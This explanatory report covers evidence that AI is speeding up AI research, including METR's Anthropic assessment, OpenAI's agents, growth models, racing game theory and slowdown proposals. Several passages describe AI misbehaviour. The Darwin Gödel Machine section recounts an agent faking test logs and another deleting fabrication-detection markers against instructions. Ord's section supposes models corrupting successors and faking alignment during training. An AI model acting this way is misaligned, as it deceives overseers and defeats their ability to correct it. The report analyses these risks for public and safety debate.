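Companies can also measure how much code they produce. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this figure that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagree.

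The inference depends on whether writing more code requires more of a researcher's other work. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and every line of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning experiments and reading results. Even instant coding could then only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise suggests that the other work doesn't limit output so strictly, if the new code is as useful and concise as the old. One reader who replied to Kwa doubts that more code means more results. In this reader's experience, AI makes it easier to test product ideas, but good ones turn up about as often as before.

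### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The scores covered unreleased models, though METR did not test them itself. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

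Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's index treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as

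score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the models and benchmarks together. If a is 1, a model whose ability is 1 above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model 5 above it should score 99.3%. Beyond that, even a large gain in ability hardly changes the score. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly in this position, which makes the newest models hard to measure.

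METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result depends on assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, and other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

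METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026. If the pace has doubled and AI explains 80% of the extra progress, then without AI Anthropic would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

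The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests a different cause. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, and its scores on Epoch's public index began to rise about twice as fast. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, so its acceleration may just be the same benefit from reasoning training, arriving later. This fits METR's view that other factors mattered at first, and it could be part of the explanation even if AI assistance now matters more. The next year or two should help to separate the two causes, because growing help from AI should make Anthropic's progress accelerate further, but a single change in training method should not.

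Outsiders cannot settle this question with the published evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of METR's most important conclusions, but readers cannot check much of the evidence for it.

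### What a doubling would require

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each normally supplies half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

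Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two are equally important, research output can be written as

√(labour × experimental compute).

Tripling output without extra compute then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gets a range of four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times.

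Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But METR treated these polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. The calculation is also sensitive to its starting point. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, and algorithms normally supply half of it, the first two steps give a rise in labour of about 2.6 times.

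### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. A private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models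 available in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

At the start of November, Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. The company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

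Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The two positions are closer than they seem, because they may use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI made much difference. Progress could therefore be twice as fast as METR's baseline but less than twice as fast as the policy's.

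### What OpenAI's agents do

In September, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). The system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the research organisation's agents were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked.

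Researchers' use of AI is growing quickly. In August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. In November, the figure was $2,400, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000.

The November report also estimated how often agents finished research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

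| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The work that agents do worst will increasingly limit the speed of AI research as a whole.

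These rates are hard to compare with the results of a trial. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents do worse on tasks that are hard to judge, the figures overstate their performance. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents. They may now hand over harder tasks than they did in March, and if so, the figures understate the improvement.

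People still direct much of the work. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a very small part of the agents' output. Agents have been more useful for fixing problems with OpenAI's research software. One team stopped holding help sessions for researchers after attendance fell. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the available compute had also grown substantially, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

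### Which changes count as improvements?

AlphaEvolve could easily test whether a change to the matrix kernel was an improvement, because a computer can quickly time a kernel and check its output. A new training method is much harder to assess, because testing it may require an expensive training run and the gain may be too small to see in the results.

Suppose two versions of a coding agent each solve about half of the tasks in a benchmark. With 200 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If an engineer tests the versions on separate sets of tasks, each set needs around 20,000 tasks before a true gain of one point is twice the standard error of the difference. Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces this number, but a long series of small improvements still requires a lot of testing.

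Agents also exploit faulty scoring. During the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, one agent faked a log of passing tests that it had not run. The researchers then scored agents on reducing such fabrications. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect them, although the researchers had told it not to. The researchers found the trick because the system records every change. A company whose agents make thousands of changes a day would have to catch most such tricks automatically, perhaps with another AI system that might share the agents' blind spots.

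### Narrow and broad improvement

The work that AI already does best is also the easiest to score reliably. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI do well at AI research and its benchmarks, from "broad" ones, which are useful across the economy. Narrow capabilities could start improving faster while broad ones improve at close to their old pace. For example, AI might get much better at making training code efficient but only slightly better at running a shop or judging a new policy.

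Cunningham and colleagues also consider how narrower progress could hold back AI research. AI might become excellent at particular kinds of optimisation but remain poor at finding the other algorithmic improvements researchers need. OpenAI's success rates are consistent with this, though they come from one company at one point in time.

METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence about broad capabilities. Epoch staff found that no model fully met their standards, but they were testing a different and in some ways more demanding kind of work. Both results could be right, in which case the feedback loop in AI research could be getting stronger while the resulting systems remain unreliable advisers on social questions. The loop may eventually depend on broad abilities too, since choosing a research direction takes judgement that nobody can score quickly.

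### Commercial interest

Anthropic reported its expected acceleration while preparing to sell shares, and OpenAI sells the coding agents whose usefulness it was measuring. Both could benefit if investors believed that the companies' research was about to speed up. A start-up founder quoted in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) says that laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year", and that the key to doing so is managing investors' expectations and showing revenue growth.

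Other critics think the companies' language makes an old practice sound new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that researchers had used models for years to help write the code for their successors. He says in the interview, carried in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), that earlier attempts to have AI train and improve new systems brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. The same article reports Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research and development. Anthropic uses "leads" to mean that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

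The companies also have reasons to play down their progress, because evidence of rapid self-improvement can alarm the public and lead to regulation. Anthropic's public statement in August was more cautious than its private estimate. The companies' commercial interests therefore make their figures less trustworthy, but we can't tell from those interests whether the figures are too high or too low.

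METR's work is valuable partly because it has no products to sell, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledges that criticising redactions could make them less willing to grant it. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

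### What researchers and forecasters expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, before most of this evidence existed. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first helps with programming, then takes over parts of the research, and finally runs complete research cycles. They disagreed about how soon this would happen and what would follow. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

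The interviews are a good guide to the arguments but not to how common each opinion is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many participants through papers on self-improvement or through personal contacts, so people with a strong interest in the subject were more likely to take part.

Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models that could speed up AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected them to release such models. The most common reason given for keeping them was to stay ahead of competitors. Another was the shortage of chips. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research work worth $1 million in salaries, so renting the chips to customers would be wasteful. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, outsiders who see only public models could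 infer a single jump in ability, but Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look more likely.

METR's result surprised many specialists. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The AI Futures Project's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was a sharp change from its earlier views. Previously, even the author who expected this soonest gave only even odds of it happening before 2029. The new forecast assumes that people do not deliberately slow development much. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

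Tom Davidson is less convinced that accelerating progress will follow so quickly from the full automation of AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects full automation much sooner than before, because AI is better at the work than he had realised and is improving faster. But he has only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress will then keep accelerating. He argues that a doubling without faster growth in compute counts against the strictest theories of a compute bottleneck, though a shortage of compute could still slow research later.

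The AI Futures forecasts depend more heavily on AI having caused Anthropic's acceleration, since METR's estimate is their main evidence. If most of the increase came from reasoning training, Anthropic could keep its new pace for years without its models getting much closer to replacing its researchers.

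## If AI improved itself quickly, what would change elsewhere, and could people steer it?

Faster progress in AI would matter to most people only if it led to new medicines, machines and materials. AI researchers can test many of their ideas on computers within days, but a cancer researcher has to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond, and a company with a new kind of battery has to build a factory. These delays could keep the effects of faster AI progress mostly inside AI companies for years, though they could also spread quickly to other technologies.

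### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that change could be rapid. They illustrate a century of progress in ten years by imagining the century that began in 1925 compressed into a decade. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would take place in late 1925, people would walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the first test of an atomic bomb would come only about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

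MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument concerns total research effort, which is the number of human and AI researchers multiplied by their productivity. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and they estimate that each unit of it supports about ten times as much AI work as the year before, so AI research effort grows 25-fold a year. As long as AI does little of the world's research, this growth hardly affects the total. Once AI does as much research as people, the total grows at close to AI's own rate.

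Using an equation like Jones's, they then estimate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to rise at least 600-fold during that decade. A simpler calculation gives a similar figure. If research effort grew by 4% a year, people would do about 1,260 times as much research over the next century as they do in a year now. To do all of it in ten years, they would have to almost double their research effort every year, ending at about 850 times today's level.

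Even their conservative scenario easily exceeds this. It assumes that training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human research effort, and that AI never speeds up its own improvement. Efficiency still rises 2.5-fold a year and computing power twofold, so AI's research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this would be enough for more than 300 years of progress at today's rate.

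The 25-fold estimate may be too high. Tadepalli's figure for how quickly AI gets cheaper to run was about 2.5-fold a year, not tenfold, which would reduce the total to about sixfold. But sixfold growth is still far more than the argument needs. A more serious doubt is whether research effort is the limiting factor. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for slow experiments and limited equipment by raising the required effort tenfold, but tenfold is a guess, and no amount of extra thinking would be enough if results depended on a fixed number of laboratories.

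They reply that AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into choosing the most informative experiments and analysing the data. Simulations could replace some experiments, and robots could eventually build more laboratories and factories, though people would have to help build the first capable robots. They also point out that a century of progress on average does not require every field to advance. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance fast enough to make up for a standstill in particle physics or medicine.

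### Weak links

Averaging across fields can mislead about living standards, though it makes sense for counting discoveries. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that growth may depend more on tasks that are essential and hard to improve than on what an economy does well. In later work, Charles Jones calls these tasks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

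If AI instantly does the work that takes half of a project's time, the project goes only twice as fast. More generally, if AI removes a share *a* of the time and the remaining steps must follow one another as before, the project goes 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) times as fast.

| Share of the time that AI removes | Speed of the project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

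A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold acceleration, so AI would have to cut the time a typical project takes by 90%.

The same logic applies to a whole economy if people cannot easily replace one good with another. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, if an industry that makes up 5% of the economy became infinitely productive, total output would rise by only about 5%. Its products would become almost free, and people would spend their money on things that were still scarce. Something like this has happened to farming, which has become far more productive and now makes up a small part of rich economies.

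However, weak links do not rule out explosive growth. Aghion and his co-authors also worked out conditions under which automation could cause it, and the table suggests why. Going from 98% to 99% automation doubles the speed of the project, just as going from nothing to 50% does. If AI keeps halving the work that remains, the speed of progress keeps doubling. The dispute is then about how long it would take to automate the last few tasks.

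Some steps in drug development are very hard to speed up. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, but only trials in patients can establish whether it is safe and works. Those trials would take just as long even if AI had found the drug in an afternoon. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

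AI could greatly increase the number of new drugs even if each one still took a long time to arrive. If AI found a hundred good candidates in the time it now takes to find one, companies could test many of them at once, and after the first few years new treatments would arrive much more often. Companies would need enough patients and hospitals for all the trials, which could be difficult for a rare disease. Regulators would also have to keep up, as Amodei has warned.

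### From invention to use

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change for another reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the time people and organisations take to change how they work. They compare AI to electricity, which they count as a "normal" technology even though it transformed the economy. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned buildings and production lines around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

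The pace of adoption so far is weak evidence about the next ten years, because models that can do a skilled person's day of work are so new that most employers have barely begun to reorganise around them. The comparison with electricity may also be too pessimistic. Unlike an electric motor, an AI system can help employers reorganise, by writing the software and training the staff needed to use it.

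Slow adoption elsewhere would not necessarily slow self-improvement. AI companies use their own tools as soon as they work. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better AI can raise a single company's revenue, which lets it buy more chips and data to improve its AI further, even if the effect on the whole economy is too small to notice. AI could then advance very quickly while hospitals, schools and parliaments changed at their usual pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with a world in which technology progressed as it did over the last century but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

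### Why self-improvement could be dangerous

Ord gives four reasons for concern. First, self-improvement would probably speed up AI's abilities more than it speeds up safety research, a company's deliberations or the public's understanding. It could also produce larger jumps between one released model and the next. People learn a good deal from the faults of moderately powerful systems, and they would lose that chance if a jump skipped that stage.

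The gap between competitors would widen too. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a rival six months behind has about a third as much as the leader. If growth speeds up to a hundredfold a year, that rival has only a tenth as much. Ord thinks this would make it more likely that one company or country ends up with most of the power.

He still worries that a single AI system with the wrong aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors. A model that writes training data, grades answers or edits training code has many chances to influence the next model, and people cannot check everything it produces.

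A model might also pass on its aims by protecting them during its own training. If it understood that training strengthens whatever earns a high score, it could give the answers its trainers expect so that training would leave its aims unchanged. Even a model trying to protect its developers' goals could be mistaken about what they want, and its resistance to correction would make that mistake hard to fix.

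### Starting because a rival might

Companies often defend risky work by saying that a competitor would do it anyway. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, examines this argument with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Two players, such as companies or countries, each choose whether to start a self-improvement project. A player that starts one gains 1, but each project also causes expected damage of *r*, which both players suffer equally.

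If both start and the risks add up, each player gets 1 − 2*r*. A player that starts alone gets 1 − *r*, while the other gets −*r*. If neither starts, both get 0. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which a second project adds no risk. This would be true if self-improvement either always ended in disaster or never did, whoever started it. Each player then gets 1 − *r* when both start. The table gives one player's result in each case.

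| Damage and type of risk | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = ¼, risks add up | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| *r* = ¾, risks add up | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| *r* = 1½, risks add up | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| *r* = 1½, second project adds no risk | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

When the risks add up, starting changes a player's result by 1 − *r* whatever the rival does. If *r* is ¼, both players start and end up better off than if neither had. If *r* is ¾, both still start, although each would be better off if neither did. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it occurs whenever *r* is between ½ and 1. If *r* is 1½, starting makes a player worse off, so a player has no reason to start even if the rival does.

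The excuse works better in the bottom row. If the rival has already started, the danger exists anyway, and a player that joins in at least gets the benefit. Both starting is therefore stable, but neither starting is also stable, and it is better for both players. Conitzer compares the players to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone. But if one tenant lights candles regardless, the other can no longer save the house by not lighting any. Conitzer suggests that people could drift into this situation out of habit, because they have always lit much smaller candles.

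The two kinds of game call for different agreements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by cheating even if the other keeps its promise, so an agreement needs a penalty. With *r* at ¾, any penalty above ¼ would be enough. In the flammable house, neither side wants to cheat if it trusts the other, and the greater the danger, the less trust it needs. With *r* at 1½, a player should hold back if it thinks the rival is less than one-third likely to start. With *r* at 10, that threshold rises to 90%.

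Among other simplifications, the model gives both players the same estimate of the danger, but a company that believes *r* is ¼ will start in either version of the game. It also assumes that a rival's success does no harm beyond the shared damage, an assumption few governments would accept. Conitzer thinks the true risk lies between the two extremes, and that nobody understands it well enough to say what *r* is.

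Conitzer saw this at an event in October, where his working group had to list the conditions under which self-improvement should go ahead. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the participants were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a much stronger version of today's AI that still worked mainly through computers, while others pictured AI that ran its own factories, or that understood the world in ways people could not follow. Better computer security might be adequate preparation for a stronger version of today's AI, but it would do little about AI whose understanding people could not follow.

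### The case for building it anyway

Jeff Clune, who helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, has since co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence to work on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says he has lost sleep over the decision and gives three reasons for it. He expects the benefits, including cures for all diseases, to outweigh the harm. He also believes people will inevitably build self-improving AI, so those who care about safety should be among the builders. Finally, he says the same methods can make AI safer, for instance by automatically searching for a model's dangerous failures so developers can fix them.

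The benefits are a strong reason to build such AI eventually, but a weaker reason to hurry. Delaying AI research by two months would delay a cure by about two months at most, and by less if clinical trials were the main obstacle. People who died in the meantime would still lose the chance to be cured, so whether the delay is worth accepting depends on how much it would reduce the danger.

Clune's belief in inevitability resembles the reasoning of someone who takes a risk because others will take it anyway. This may be sound for one researcher, whose quitting would change little. But if every capable researcher reasons this way, they help bring about the outcome they consider inevitable. Clune also runs a company, which may give him an interest in this view, though he held his views about the technology long before he founded it.

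The safety argument is the most practical of the three because automatic searches can try far more attacks on a model than human testers can, though they cannot show that no failures remain. Some researchers want to go further and have AI do all the research on aligning its successors. Conitzer objects that building this AI would be the last alignment work people did, so they would have to get it right without fully understanding what it was for.

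### Proposals to slow it down

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed.

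ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the international agreements that Amodei proposed, from the easiest to the hardest:

- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
- tests of new models before release, possibly through a global standards body;
- a "speed limit" on AI that develops improved versions of itself.

Amodei argues that a country could slow from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" without losing much strategic advantage, and that this could make everyone much safer. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. This limit would be harder to verify, because spy satellites could count missile silos but can't show whether a data centre is serving customers or training a successor model. Another of his proposals would help by giving outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops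 at AI companies, with access like an employee's. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

At the end of November Amodei announced a small speed limit at Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that the wait could grow. Waiting 14 days would add only about 8% to a six-month cycle between models, but almost half to a cycle that self-improvement had cut to one month. A fixed wait therefore matters most when progress is fastest. It also sets a minimum generation time, which in Ord's analysis rules out growth towards infinity by a fixed date. But the limit applies to only one company, which can continue its research with older models during the wait.

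Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends on how people build and govern it, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In terms of Conitzer's game, Amodei thinks careful developers can lower *r*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is less sure. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), it says there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. It believes, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control them.

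The letter prompted Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, to call on 30 November for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his four proposed guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good and be kept from bad actors. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt them in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027.

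None of the four guardrails limits how fast AI can change, although the first might require a limit if AI began to change faster than people could inspect it. G20 leaders will not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait that long to act. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about ten times longer by then. The AI Security Institute plans to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

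### Could a slowdown hold?

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that a slowdown is "literally impossible". He doubts that Amodei really wants one and thinks Musk would never slow down, whatever China does. ABC News lists other obstacles: American companies compete with one another as well as with Chinese ones, investors expect growth, and the White House does not want to lose its lead over China. President Trump has blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI.

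A rule would also need a definition that companies could not easily avoid. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) notes that some companies use the term for any help that AI gives in improving models, while others reserve it for AI that works without people. Banning any such help would outlaw ordinary practice at every large AI company, while banning only AI that works without people might allow almost everything, as long as a person gave nominal approval. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, calls full autonomy probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity", but companies could come very close to it before the narrower ban applied. Some of the restrictions Ord lists are easier to measure, such as a limit on how much a model's abilities may increase each month, or a compulsory pause at set levels of ability.

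"Literally impossible" is still too strong. Companies sometimes accept delays that cost them money, and OpenAI said in September that it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work. A company that is ahead can also slow down without an agreement, at least for a time. Suppose it leads by six months and halves its pace. A rival that continues at the leader's old pace would gain half a month every month and catch up in a year. For Anthropic, halving its pace would mean returning to roughly its speed before October 2025.
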